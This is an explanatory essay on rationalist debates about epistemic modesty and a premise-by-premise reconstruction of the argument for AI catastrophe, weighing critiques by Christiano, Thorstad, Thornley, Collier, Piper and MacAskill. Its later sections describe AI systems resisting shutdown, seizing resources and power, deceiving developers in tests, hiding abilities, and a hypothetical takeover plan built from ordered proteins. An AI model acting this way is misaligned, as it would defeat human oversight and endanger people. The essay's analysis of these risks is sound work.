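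This evidence comes from one patient, with no comparison group, and Yudkowsky would be "moderately surprised" if the treatment worked reliably. In 2022 Julia Sandkühler and colleagues published a small randomised trial of a similar idea. For four weeks, some patients spent hours a day in a very bright room and others used a standard light box for half an hour a day. Both groups improved by about the same amount. Yudkowsky was right that researchers can leave an obvious and cheap idea untested for years, but the trial did not find it better than the treatment doctors already recommended.

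He calls both examples cherry-picked and also mentions some failures. He now considers it a bad mistake to have endorsed the journalist Gary Taubes's theories about obesity. The friend who questioned his view of Japan also won a bet against him by predicting faster progress on certain measures of AI performance.

### The case against modesty

Epistemic modesty means moving your beliefs close to those of the relevant experts, or of people who can judge the question as well as you can. The software developer Hal Finney went further and adopted the majority's view by default, because he thought humanity's average opinion was probably less biased than his own.

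*Hero Licensing* (Yudkowsky, 2017) attacks modesty through an imaginary conversation set in 2010, when Yudkowsky has just started his Harry Potter story. A masked visitor from 2014 asks him how likely the story is to achieve several successes, including becoming the most reviewed of more than 500,000 Harry Potter stories on its website. Yudkowsky thinks odds of 20 to 1 against are too pessimistic and 4 to 1 against too optimistic, so he settles on about 9 to 1 against, or a 10% chance.

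A sceptic called Pat Modesto thinks a 0.1% chance would be generous. Pat dismisses 90% of the stories as bad and 90% of the rest as uninspired, which leaves 5,000 serious rivals. If Yudkowsky is in the top tenth of those, he has a 1-in-500 chance of being the best, and Pat halves that to allow for stories on other sites. Pat is also appalled that Yudkowsky hasn't written any Harry Potter fiction before or even read all the original books.

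Yudkowsky calls this "demanding to see my hero license". He has read the best of the competing stories, so he doesn't think he would learn much more from how many there are. When Pat reminds him that being wrong feels like being right, he answers that Pat could say this to anyone, so it doesn't help show who is right. A sceptic can also pick a comparison group that predicts failure for almost any ambitious project. Yudkowsky thinks people often do this because they dislike seeing someone of low status attempt something important.

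The story succeeded. If Yudkowsky and Pat had made these forecasts in 2010, its success would favour his over Pat's by 100 to 1. But he wrote most of the dialogue in 2014, when he already knew the outcome, and the 10% is his reconstruction of what he would have said. It's also hard to judge a person's forecasts from the project that went well. As for status, Yudkowsky accepts that we should judge an idea before psychoanalysing the people who hold it, and Pat may be right about most first-time authors even if Pat is a snob.

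### The case for modesty

Pat makes one objection that the dialogue doesn't really answer. The only reason Yudkowsky's character can give for expecting to succeed is that he knows the book he has in his head, and Pat points out that people with bad physics theories say the same sort of thing. Cranks have inside views too, often very detailed ones, and a theory of broken incentives gives them a reason to ignore every physicist who disagrees.

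The most thorough defence of modesty from inside these movements is Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). Lewis, an effective altruist, argues that you should give your own conviction no more weight than that of any equally good judge. Suppose Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. They are equally good at identifying trees and have discussed all the evidence. An outsider who knows nothing about trees should say 60%, because he has no reason to favour either of them. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should say 60% too, because the right answer can't depend on which of them you are.

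Larger groups do better still if their mistakes are independent. If people guessing the number of sweets in a jar are typically off by 100, the average of 100 guesses will typically be off by only 100/√100, or 10. Averaging doesn't remove a mistake that everyone shares. Suppose the shape of the jar makes each person's guess 80 too low, on top of their individual error. The average will then typically be off by about √(80² + 10²), or 81.

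Yudkowsky's theory is about shared mistakes of this kind. But one unbiased outsider, who is typically off by 100, still does worse than the biased crowd. To overrule biased experts, you have to be more accurate than they are, bias included, which is why Lewis asks would-be debunkers, "How are you better?" An amateur economist may have the same political biases as the professionals and know much less economics.

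Rationalists often support modesty with Aumann's agreement theorem. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two people who start with the same prior and update correctly can't "agree to disagree" about a probability if their current probabilities are common knowledge, even if they have seen different evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on.

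Lewis borrows an example from Finney. Someone flips two coins, shows you the first and shows your friend the second. Both are heads. You each say there's a 50% chance that both coins are heads. Your friend would have said 0% after seeing tails, so you now know the second coin is heads. Your friend can work out the first in the same way, and you both move to 100%. Averaging your estimates would have left you both at 50%, so Aumann's theorem doesn't prove that people should average their opinions. Lewis admits that simple averaging doesn't quite work as a general rule.

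The theorem's assumptions are also very strong. The blog post *Epistemic modesty* (2017) starts from the case of someone exactly as intelligent, rational and well informed as you, with the same prior, but it's hard to know whether you have ever met such a person. Yudkowsky accepts that perfectly unbiased people with the same priors wouldn't end up disagreeing, but denies that humans are like that. If two people keep disagreeing, the theorem implies that they don't meet all its conditions, but not which of them should change their mind.

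Modesty also has problems. You have to decide who the experts are, which may require understanding the question. In the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would probably have said that a vastly more powerful bomb was impossible, while physicists on the Manhattan Project knew it was possible. Few philosophers accept modesty as strong as Lewis's, so a modest person should apparently reject it too. Lewis makes an exception for beliefs about modesty itself, and concedes that this is inelegant. Marc-Kevin Daoust defends a more limited position in *Should Agents Be Immodest?* Many philosophers think you must regard your own standards of reasoning as among the best available to you, but Daoust argues that you needn't do so in groups that reason together, such as juries.

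### Is LessWrong against science?

In 2015, two years before the book, the blogger Topher (Chris) Hallquist had accused LessWrong of being "against scientific rationality" and having "crackpot tendencies". He was no enemy of unusual ideas. He had donated to work on AI risk and signed up for cryonics, which means having your body frozen after death in the hope that future technology can revive you. Alexander replied in *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality*, where he counted four charges against Yudkowsky:

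| Hallquist's charge | Alexander's answer | What Alexander concedes |
|---|---|---|
| He treats many-worlds as an open-and-shut case | He warned readers that physicists disagree and told them to check other explanations | His confidence is remarkable when top physicists disagree |
| He thinks hard philosophical problems are easy | Nearly everyone does, including Hallquist, who dismisses Aquinas | Alexander has done it too |
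| He is sure that cryonics will work | He never said so, and his real estimate may be nearer 6% | He is overconfident about the core technology |
| He trusts Taubes on diet | Hallquist misunderstands Taubes and mocks some claims that leading nutrition scientists accept | Taubes's main theory is wrong, and Yudkowsky read him naively |

Alexander's answer about cryonics is the strongest, because Hallquist seems to have attributed to Yudkowsky a certainty he never expressed. The 6% figure is shaky, though, because Yudkowsky gave only one of the three probabilities behind it and Alexander guessed the other two. The answer about philosophy is weaker, because if almost everyone is overconfident about philosophy, then everyone should be more modest, including Yudkowsky. Alexander also says that he finds Yudkowsky "overconfident as heck a lot of the time" and has told him so.

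Hallquist mainly argued that real people need the rules of science, even if an ideal reasoner wouldn't. He wrote that throwing them out would be like advocating anarchism because we wouldn't need police if Superman existed. Alexander answered that he wants to add to the rules. His example is a well-conducted analysis of many experiments that found overwhelming statistical evidence for psychic powers. Most scientists still don't believe in psychic powers because they considered them so unlikely to begin with, and Alexander thinks they are right.

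He also had a practical reason for learning to judge evidence himself. As a psychiatrist in training, he took patients' questions to two of the best psychiatrists in his state, who often gave him opposite answers, and he still had to tell the patients something. But he didn't claim to know when to trust himself over the experts. In the comments he called this probably his "biggest epistemological puzzle" and said he knew nobody with a principled answer.

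### Can you hold two beliefs at once?

Lewis suggests keeping two probabilities, one based only on your own judgment and an "all things considered" one that also takes other people's views into account. One commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* proposed calling the first an "impression".

Separating people's own impressions from the beliefs they hold after considering others' opinions helps groups avoid counting the same opinion twice. Suppose Adam is initially 80% sure that a tree is an oak, while Beatrice and Charlie are each 40% sure. The average of their impressions is 53%. But if Beatrice has already moved to 60% after hearing Adam's view and reports only that, Charlie will average 80%, 60% and 40% and get 60%, counting Adam's impression one and a half times. People should therefore tell each other their impressions but normally act on their adjusted beliefs. Keeping both also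 lets a scientist spend years on a theory that she thinks is probably wrong, in case it turns out to be right.

Lewis and Yudkowsky would disagree about how much your own impression should count towards your final estimate. Lewis would treat it as one opinion among many, while Yudkowsky would give it far more weight wherever he thinks the experts have bad incentives. The disagreement hardly matters when a test is cheap. Even someone who thought the light bulbs had only a 5% chance of working might spend $600 on them to try to relieve a crippling depression.

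Deferring to experts matters more when one person's decision affects everybody. Lewis quotes Sumner, the blogger whom Yudkowsky trusted over the Bank of Japan, as saying that economists like him should keep arguing for their own views but, if made dictator, should "implement the consensus view of optimal policy, not our own".

Or suppose that ten of a hundred equally good judges think there's a 90% chance of an AI catastrophe, and the other ninety think 5%. Under Lewis's rule, all hundred should move to about 13.5%. That would still justify expensive precautions, and most of the judges would become much more worried. But the original ten might have to give up demands that made sense only at 90%. Whether they should depends on whether the other ninety really are equally good judges of this question.

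## How is the case for AI catastrophe built from first principles?

The argument that AI will probably kill everyone has six main steps. Some are general claims about intelligence and goals, which you could assess without knowing how AI is built. Others are claims about how engineers train AI systems, so experiments can provide evidence for or against them.

Richard Ngo, who debated Yudkowsky in 2021, gives a cautious version in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). AGI means artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can. Humans control the world, and chimpanzees don't, because our intelligence lets us coordinate large societies and use advanced technology. If we build AIs that are better than us at these things and they don't want to obey us, humanity could become the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo calls this argument plausible.

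Yudkowsky is much more confident of disaster. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) he gives more than forty reasons to expect it, which his original preamble describes as "a poorly organized list of individual rants". He would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he doesn't think we are on course for even that. But he believes alignment is possible. He thinks we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that work.

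In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written for the general public, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods even remotely like today's. Critics have found the steps of the argument hard to identify. Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, complains in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that nearly every chapter opens with a parable or is itself a story. Kelsey Piper, a journalist who agrees with about half of the book, writes in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* that she had to reconstruct half of its argument herself. The premises below are also a reconstruction, from all three versions.

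| Premise | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| 1. AI far more intelligent than humans is possible and would be very powerful | Conceptual, plus a forecast about speed |
| 2. Capable agents act as if they are maximising something | Conceptual in one version, about training in another |
| 3. Almost any goal can go with high intelligence | Conceptual |
| 4. Most goals make survival and resources useful | Conceptual |
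| 5. Training doesn't reliably give an AI the intended goal | About training |
| 6. Alignment has to work on the first critical try | Partly conceptual, partly about how AI develops |

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the technique of training AI on human feedback, answered *AGI Ruin* within weeks in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). It lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements, and is a good guide to which premises other researchers worried about AI catastrophe accept.

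### 1. Intelligence far above the human level

Human brains had to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, so it would be strange if they were as intelligent as anything could be. Yudkowsky's favourite example of AI surpassing humans is AlphaZero, which overtook everything humans had learned about the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. Its progress did not slow when it reached the level of the best human players.

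Piper draws on her experience as a parent to argue that such a mind would be powerful. Small children will lie to one parent about what the other said, without realising that the two can text each other. They are astonished when an adult sees superglue on the floor and on their hands and works out what happened. She thinks most plans to trap or trick a superintelligence are like five-year-olds planning a cookie raid. In Yudkowsky's example, which resembles the plot of *That Alien Message*, the AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, persuades someone to mix the results, and so gets microscopic machines that can kill everyone at once. The premise requires that some plan would work, but not necessarily this one.

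People disagree more about how quickly AI could get there. An AI that is good at AI research could help build a better one, which could build a better one still. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in "Against the singularity hypothesis" that we don't have enough evidence to expect this process to take AI far beyond us within months or a few years. Riley Harris, who summarised the paper, sets out his reasons:

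- Ideas get harder to find. Chipmakers kept doubling the capacity of their hardware about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but they had to spend vastly more on research to do it. By one estimate, research productivity fell eighteenfold.
- The slowest part of a process limits the whole. If experiments take half the time in a project and an AI does everything else instantly, the project finishes only twice as fast.
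- Physical and financial limits get in the way. It becomes ever more expensive to squeeze more transistors into the same space.
- Better hardware brings modest gains. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, or about 33 million times. But in chess, Go and weather prediction, exponential improvements in hardware have produced only linear gains in performance. Since 33 million is about 25 doublings, that means something like 25 equal steps forward.

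Thorstad also finds the positive arguments weak. The philosopher David Chalmers suggested that a small advantage in intelligence seems to bring a large advantage in design ability, since Alan Turing could design a computer while the average person could design hardly anything of the kind. Thorstad answers that this may be true at one point in history but not at every later stage.

A commenter on Harris's summary replied that growth can accelerate even when ideas get much harder to find. Suppose each doubling of AI capability takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before. With a fixed number of human researchers, progress slows. But if AIs do the research and their monthly output doubles with each doubling of capability, each doubling takes 1.5/2, or three-quarters, as long as the last. If the first takes a year, the second takes nine months and the third about seven, and in theory infinitely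 many fit into four years. If each doubling instead takes three times as much research as the one before, progress slows even with AI researchers.

Thorstad answered that he never claimed diminishing returns were decisive, only that anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion needs a strong argument to overcome them. That seems fair, but his historical figures come from human research, so they can't show whether diminishing returns would prevent an explosion if AIs did the research.

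Many people who reject Yudkowsky's picture still expect very fast change. The philosopher William MacAskill, in a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), guesses that once AI fully automates AI research, we will get three to five years' worth of progress in one year, with perhaps a 10% to 20% chance of a much larger explosion. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that AI will eventually be "wildly superhuman", and that the world could become unrecognisable within years or even months of AI first having a large effect on it. But he thinks AIs will help with research a little at first and then gradually more, without a sudden threshold at which an AI becomes able to improve itself.

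### 2. Agents that maximise something

A superintelligence that only answered questions would be much less frightening than one with plans of its own. To argue that a superintelligence would have such plans, Yudkowsky has long relied on expected utility theory, which Ngo asked him to defend with successful predictions. The case for the theory usually starts with a "money pump".

Suppose Maria would rather visit Athens than Berlin, Berlin than Cairo, and Cairo than Athens. She has a ticket to Athens and will pay a dollar to swap any ticket for one she prefers.

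1. She swaps Athens for Cairo and pays $1.
2. She swaps Cairo for Berlin and pays $1.
3. She swaps Berlin for Athens and pays $1.

Maria now has the ticket she started with and three dollars less, and she is willing to make the same trades again. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses cases like this to defend expected utility theory as a standard of rationality. Writers on AI safety use them to predict that a very capable AI would act as if it were maximising expected utility. They argue that such an AI wouldn't keep throwing away things it values, so its preferences would have to be consistent, and an agent with consistent preferences acts this way.

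The last step comes from a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that you can describe an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: Given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z. Maria fails this one.
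- Independence: If it prefers X to Y, it still prefers X when you mix both with the same chance of some third thing.
- Continuity: If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it will give up a certain Y for a gamble on X, provided that the risk of ending up with Z is small enough. It will also prefer a certain Y to the gamble if that risk is large enough.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley points out that nothing in this theorem concerns losing money. AI safety writers had claimed for years that theorems show that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will end up with less than it could have had. Thornley checked the theorems they cited and found that none proves this. Some, for example, constrain only an agent's beliefs, and another assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

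You can still argue for each condition with a money pump, but Thornley thinks the argument fails for completeness. A woman might be unable to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her choose it. It probably wouldn't, so she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

Someone could try to exploit her by giving her the egg and a dollar, then offering to swap them for the album. She may agree, since she doesn't prefer either. If she then agrees to swap the album for the egg alone, she has lost a dollar. But she can protect herself by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Under this rule she keeps the album, which doesn't go against her preferences because she never preferred the egg to it. Thornley shows that the rule always works if she knows what trades are coming,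 can think ahead, and always prefers X to Z when she prefers X to Y and Y to Z. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three conditions assume completeness, so they don't work against her either.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he could supply the missing theorem himself. He argued that if you have no preference between two goods, he can swap them in whichever direction completes the money pump, and you won't object. But Thornley's rule gives you a reason to object. Another commenter asked whether following the rule differs from coming to prefer the album. It differs slightly, because a woman who had never held the extra dollar could still choose either one.

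Thornley is right that no theorem shows a capable AI must maximise expected utility. Even if one did, it wouldn't prove that the AI is dangerous, since a machine that never moves is also maximising something, namely stillness. The argument for catastrophe requires an AI with long-term goals about the outside world, and decision theory alone doesn't show that a capable AI would have them.

Ngo expects such goals for a different reason. In the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles*, he argues that many training environments reward the pursuit of goals, and that some of these goals will grow in scope when the AI meets new situations. This argument is easier to check because it is about training. Piper's main complaint about the 2025 book is that it hardly defends the assumption that we can't have a superintelligence that just answers questions honestly, even though most people who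 aren't worried imagine a much better ChatGPT. She also notes that companies want "AI employees" that act independently and are spending billions of dollars on building them; this spending is better evidence for the premise than any money-pump argument.

### 3. Almost any goal

If you change the sign of a chess program's score, it will play to lose, and it will look ahead just as well as before. The orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom named, extends this to minds in general. In Yudkowsky's version, you can in principle direct intelligence towards any compact goal. The usual example is a paperclip maximiser, a superintelligence whose goal is to have as many paperclips in the universe as possible.

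Some philosophers object that a superintelligence would discover what is morally right and then want to do it. The usual reply is that understanding morality is different from caring about it, just as con artists often understand their victims' feelings very well without caring about them. If recognising a moral truth automatically motivates any agent to act on it, orthogonality is false, but few people would want humanity's survival to depend on that theory of ethics.

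A more practical worry is that the thesis covers which minds are possible, but not which ones companies are likely to build. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), her review of the book for *Asterisk* magazine, points out that the most capable systems learn from human writing, which is full of human values and ways of thinking. She adds that when these systems have harmed people, the reasons have been easy to understand. Chatbots that flatter their users into dependency do so because flattery keeps people using the product. Orthogonality therefore supports only the modest conclusion that intelligence alone won't make an AI nice.

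### 4. Survival and resources

An AI could harm us without hating us. Suppose you tell a robot to fetch coffee. It can't do so if you switch it off, so it has a reason to stop you, even if it doesn't otherwise care about staying alive. Most other goals are also easier to achieve if the AI survives, has more money, energy and computing power, and keeps anyone from changing its goal. This is called instrumental convergence. Combined with orthogonality, it means that AIs with very different goals might all try to take control from us.

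Piper finds it convincing that an AI could kill us as a side effect of using up the oxygen in the atmosphere, producing a lot of waste heat, or preventing anyone from building a rival AI. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be a remarkable coincidence if the best way to achieve an alien goal happened to include flourishing humans. They compare it to people happening to make sure that their houses always contain a prime number of stones. According to Collier, they also respond to several arguments that an AI might keep us, for example as useful workers, trading partners or pets. She finds some of their responses better than others and notes that they had made all of them by 2008.

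Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Yudkowsky thinks corrigibility runs counter to goal-directed reasoning, and compares instilling it to training a system on arithmetic and then getting it to believe that 222 + 222 = 555 as a special exception. The exception might hold for the sums in the training data, but he would expect it to fail on new ones. He adds that MIRI tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would accept being switched off without trying to get switched off. Christiano doesn't put much weight on this failure because he thinks MIRI would also fail at most of the problems that established research fields solve routinely.

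Instrumental convergence gives an AI a reason to want power, but whether it should try to seize power also depends on its attitude to risk and on how strong we are. MacAskill mentions making deals with misaligned AIs as one way to gain time. Suppose an AI gets less out of each additional resource, so that its utility is the square root of the share of the world it controls. A deal that guarantees it 1% of the world gives it a utility of √0.01, or 0.1. A takeover attempt with a 5% chance of winning everything, and nothing if it fails, has an expected utility of only 0.05, so the AI should accept the deal. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would refuse, because a 5% chance of everything gives it five times as many on average. The cautious AI would also refuse if its chance of winning rose above 10%.

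### 5. What training puts into an AI

Engineers build a modern AI from a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. They run examples through the network and score its output, and a procedure called gradient descent nudges every parameter in the direction that would have improved the score. After a huge number of nudges the network does the task well, but nobody has written its behaviour line by line or chosen what each parameter does.

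Training selects for good behaviour, whatever causes it. An AI that wants to help people and an AI that wants to look helpful until nobody can stop it could get the same scores. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that we have no general way to put a particular goal into a system or to check that it is there.

Yudkowsky's main evidence that training can go wrong is human evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who passed on more copies of their genes, but it produced people who want sex, sweet food and friends, and hardly any who want to spread their genes as widely as possible. For most of our history this made little difference, because people who pursued those things had children. Then we became clever enough to invent contraception. Yudkowsky stresses that farming didn't break the link between our desires and having children, but a short burst of technology much later did. He therefore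 expects an AI's goals to look fine for a long time and then diverge quickly from what it was trained for.

He also has a theory of why abilities survive such a change better than goals do. Training corrects an AI's false beliefs about the world because they lead to bad predictions, but it doesn't correct a wrong goal that leads to the right behaviour in every training example. He concludes that an AI will stay competent in new situations but may not keep acting in our interests.

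Critics of the analogy point out that evolution shaped brains much less directly than gradient descent shapes neural networks. The human genome contains less than a gigabyte of information, while an adult brain has something like a hundred trillion connections, so genes can't specify each one. They build a brain with some basic drives and the ability to learn, and the rest develops through experience. Selection works only through who survives and reproduces, whereas gradient descent changes every parameter directly, many thousands of times. If something had rewired our ancestors' brains every time one of them considered avoiding pregnancy, we might care a great deal about passing on our genes.

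Yudkowsky anticipated this objection and answered that the people who make it are ignoring the only case we have seen of an optimising process producing general intelligence. But he didn't explain why direct access to the parameters wouldn't help, and one case can show that a failure is possible without showing that it is likely. The critics' argument is also incomplete, because engineers can adjust every parameter but don't know which settings correspond to which goals, so they can control only behaviour they can observe and score.

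Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better comparison for AI training than evolution, because we can shape training deliberately. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and accept correction would probably have those traits across the current range of human abilities. If the smartest of these humans carefully continued the breeding programme, it might break down only at a level of ability far beyond ours. MacAskill accepts evolution as a way to show laypeople that you don't automatically get what you trained for, but thinks it is a bad guide to how difficult alignment is.

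A second argument for the premise, called a counting argument, doesn't depend on evolution. Many different goals would make an AI behave well during training, but we would want it to have only a few of them. Proponents conclude that it will probably end up with one of the others. For example, if a thousand goals fit the training data equally well and we want only one, we have a 0.1% chance of getting it.

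The blogger segyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, objects that similar reasoning would rule out a phone's autocorrect, which finds the right word although there are far too many possibilities to check. It would also rule out neural networks in general. The vast majority of networks that fit a set of training photos of cats and dogs would get new photos wrong, yet training regularly finds one that gets them right. Training favours some solutions over others, so counting the possible solutions isn't enough to predict which one it will find.

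How likely training is to produce bad goals depends on which goals it favours. Suppose only one of 1,000 possible goals is the one we want, and training halves a goal's weight for each extra bit of length, as Solomonoff induction does for programs. If the goal we want is ten bits shorter than each of the others, it gets 1,024 times the weight of any one of them, and its probability rises from 0.1% under equal weights to 1,024/(1,024 + 999), or about 51%. If it is ten bits longer, its probability falls to about one in a million. Nobody knows how to measure the length of "be honest and helpful" inside a neural network. Counting arguments can show that good behaviour in training doesn't prove good goals, but we can't use them to work out how likely bad goals are.

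Christiano accepts much of this premise. He agrees that training an AI on a reward doesn't generally make it want that reward, and that at some level of ability a very wide range of motives would produce good scores, because an AI with almost any motive would want to keep its influence. He also agrees that an AI learns an accurate model of the world more robustly than a habit of being nice. But he thinks we mostly don't know how hard alignment is, and that Yudkowsky is far too confident about it.

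Collier has a different complaint about how the book argues for this premise. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that modern AIs are "grown, not crafted", so nobody can enter their values by hand. But Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected programmers to write AIs by hand and thought an AI's values would shift while it improved itself. Both arguments could be right, but it is suspicious that the conclusion stayed the same when the technology changed completely. Piper was uncertain before reading the book whether anyone could shape an AI's wants well enough, and she was still uncertain afterwards. She writes that companies have failed to train some behaviours reliably, yet an AI asked for 2 + 2 will answer four every time.

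### 6. The first critical try

People usually solve hard technical problems by trying things and seeing what fails. If an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, and its goals are wrong, nobody will be left to try again. Yudkowsky writes that practically all of the danger comes from this lack of a second try. He would expect ordinary science to solve alignment if researchers had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

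Developers can test weaker systems safely, but he doubts the results will carry over to stronger ones. Testing an AI that has no chance of taking over can't show what it would do if it had one, and an AI that wanted to deceive its developers would behave well in any test it recognised. He expects many other problems to appear only after AIs become capable of this kind of deception.

Yudkowsky argues that we can't just stop at weak, safe systems, because someone else will build a stronger one. He guesses that within two years of the leading developer becoming able to destroy the world, five others will be too. So he concluded in 2022 that the leader would have to use its AI for a "pivotal act" that stops everyone else. His example, which he says he doesn't advocate, is burning all the GPUs, the chips used to train AI. By 2025, he and Soares wanted governments to stop developers instead. Collier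 reports that they would make it illegal to own more than eight of the best GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. Companies use tens of thousands to train a leading model.

Christiano agrees that we have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he accuses Yudkowsky of sliding from this to a different claim, that we can't learn anything useful from earlier tries. A student pilot's first solo flight has to go well too, and it usually does, because she has already flown for many hours with an instructor. Yudkowsky worries that an AI could be like a student who behaves differently once the instructor gets out. Christiano thinks researchers can create and study this kind of deception in weaker systems. In his view, we die if they fail to solve it, but if they succeed, they can study the problems it was hiding.

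He also thinks Yudkowsky exaggerates the leap from safe systems to dangerous ones. Developers can keep training an AI as its intelligence gradually increases, rather than training it at a low level and then suddenly running it at a much higher one. Training rewards impressive work, so an AI that hid its abilities would do badly. We should therefore see systems that can almost build dangerous technology before we see ones that can. By the time AIs can double the speed of AI research, they should also be able to speed up alignment research a lot.

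Collier thinks the premise depends almost entirely on a fast takeoff. In her view, if AI improves continuously, even quite quickly, we get more than one shot. She was surprised that the book mentions fast takeoff in only two sentences of its introduction and doesn't defend it. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff. In a discussion of *More Was Possible* on LessWrong, a reader observed that Sable, the AI in the book's fictional takeover, considers improving itself rapidly and decides that it can't do so yet. Collier later conceded, in a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, that her wording had been too extreme, but she still thinks the story makes sense only if there is a radical break between the first AGI and the systems before it.

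Yudkowsky is right that there must be a first time that an AI could defeat us, however gradually it gets there. But Collier is right that the speed affects how worried we should be. If the first dangerous system is only slightly more capable than one that people have studied for months, most of what they learned will probably still apply, but much less will if it is vastly more capable. MacAskill makes a similar point in response to the claim that today's research is insufficient rather than irrelevant. He asks how anyone can be so confident that the research will be insufficient, even counting the work that future AIs will help with.

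### From the premises to a ban

Christiano thinks there is a good chance that AI will deliberately and permanently take power from humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup. He also agrees with Yudkowsky that we will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning, because companies can build profitable AI without solving alignment. His main criticism is that Yudkowsky's assertions are much stronger than the arguments for them. Christiano says that if twenty years of evidence really support Yudkowsky's intuitions, they should help him predict future events better than people who don't share them. He offered to make competing predictions.

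MacAskill puts the risk of an AI takeover in a range such as 1% to 40%, and has given 1% to 10% as his own estimate, depending on the definition. He prefers what he calls an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, which combines many technical and political measures that each help a bit, including ways to slow down an intelligence explosion. In his review of the book, he called the proposed ban extremely unlikely and possibly harmful, for example if it stopped the leading companies while others caught up. He recalls failing to persuade someone who could have doubled donations to AI safety, because this person thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development and considered that stupid.

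Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who wrote the reply to MacAskill, at first thought MacAskill was fairly relaxed about the risk. After a long exchange with the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, Bensinger decided that MacAskill probably agreed with MIRI about most of what matters for policy, such as that the situation is crazy and that governments should get involved. Shlegeris answered that Yudkowsky and Soares had built their book around a much stronger claim, that superintelligence is overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone, and had failed to justify it.

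You might want a ban even without accepting the stronger claim. Yudkowsky compares AI to an aeroplane with a 50% chance of crashing, which you would ground before having engineers check whether the problem is real. Piper isn't convinced that we must act before seeing more warning signs, and she doubts that the world will agree to a ban without proof. She guesses that the companies will build AIs that are superintelligent in some respects but not in general. Even so, she finds it outrageous that anyone is trying to build a general superintelligence, and she thinks no company has the right to hand humanity's future over to AIs.

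## How much trust does a many-step argument deserve?

If each of the six premises in the case for AI catastrophe is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is only about 26% (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). People who disagree about AI often do calculations like this, but they disagree about how much the results are worth. A long chain of plausible steps can persuade people to act on a wild conclusion, and multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make a true claim look almost impossible.

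### Following one argument or weighing many

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which looks for the most effective charities. In 2014, two years after criticising MIRI, he wrote *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* for GiveWell, describing two ways to make decisions. In sequence thinking, you build one model of the world, make your best guess about each question in it, and accept whatever follows. In cluster thinking, you consider the decision from several perspectives, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and weigh their conclusions against each other.

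A cluster thinker gives a shaky argument little weight, however extreme its conclusion. For example, a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times as promising.

Karnofsky imagines choosing between a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus and one whose research might make space colonisation a little more likely. A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each saves per dollar and then adjusts for doubts. She halves the vaccination estimate twice, once because the evidence may be too rosy and once because the organisation may be badly run. She cuts the space charity's estimate by 95% because the calculation is speculative, by 75% for doubts about the organisation, by 80% because experts seem to prefer vaccination, and by another 95% because charities like the vaccination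 one have a better record.

After all this, she has kept a quarter of the vaccination estimate and only 1/8,000 of the space estimate. But the space charity still has the higher estimate if its original figure was more than 2,000 times the vaccination charity's, which it easily could be if she thinks space colonisation would let trillions of people live.

A cluster thinker can use the same facts and choose the vaccines. He counts the space charity's huge estimate as one point in its favour, but doesn't trust it much. He has more confidence in the vaccination estimate, the experts and the track record. He doesn't have to decide how valuable space colonisation would be.

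Karnofsky thinks cluster thinking leads to better decisions, partly because one badly wrong estimate can make the result of a many-step argument badly wrong. Robin Hanson once listed ten conditions that together supported signing up for cryonics, and gave each a probability of 50% to 80%. If one of them really had a probability of 1 in 100,000, the product of his estimates would be at least 50,000 times too high. Karnofsky also asks what a drunk person should do about a clever argument for jumping from a height. Discounting the argument won't help much if the person is still drunk when deciding how much to discount it.

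He still thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, because it lets other people see exactly which assumptions to attack and can lead to good ideas that conventional wisdom would rule out. He admits that some effective altruists' views about global catastrophes struck him as naive chains of logic until he learned how much research had gone into them. GiveWell therefore uses a lot of sequence thinking to explore a topic, but less to make its final recommendations.

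Cluster thinking seems sensible for charities, which have plenty of track records to consult. Someone weighing the case for AI catastrophe in 2008 would have had little to consider besides Yudkowsky's argument, except that it sounded strange and most experts ignored it. Cluster thinking would have helped that person reject many bad arguments, but it would also have led them to reject a good one.

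### How Carlsmith got 5%

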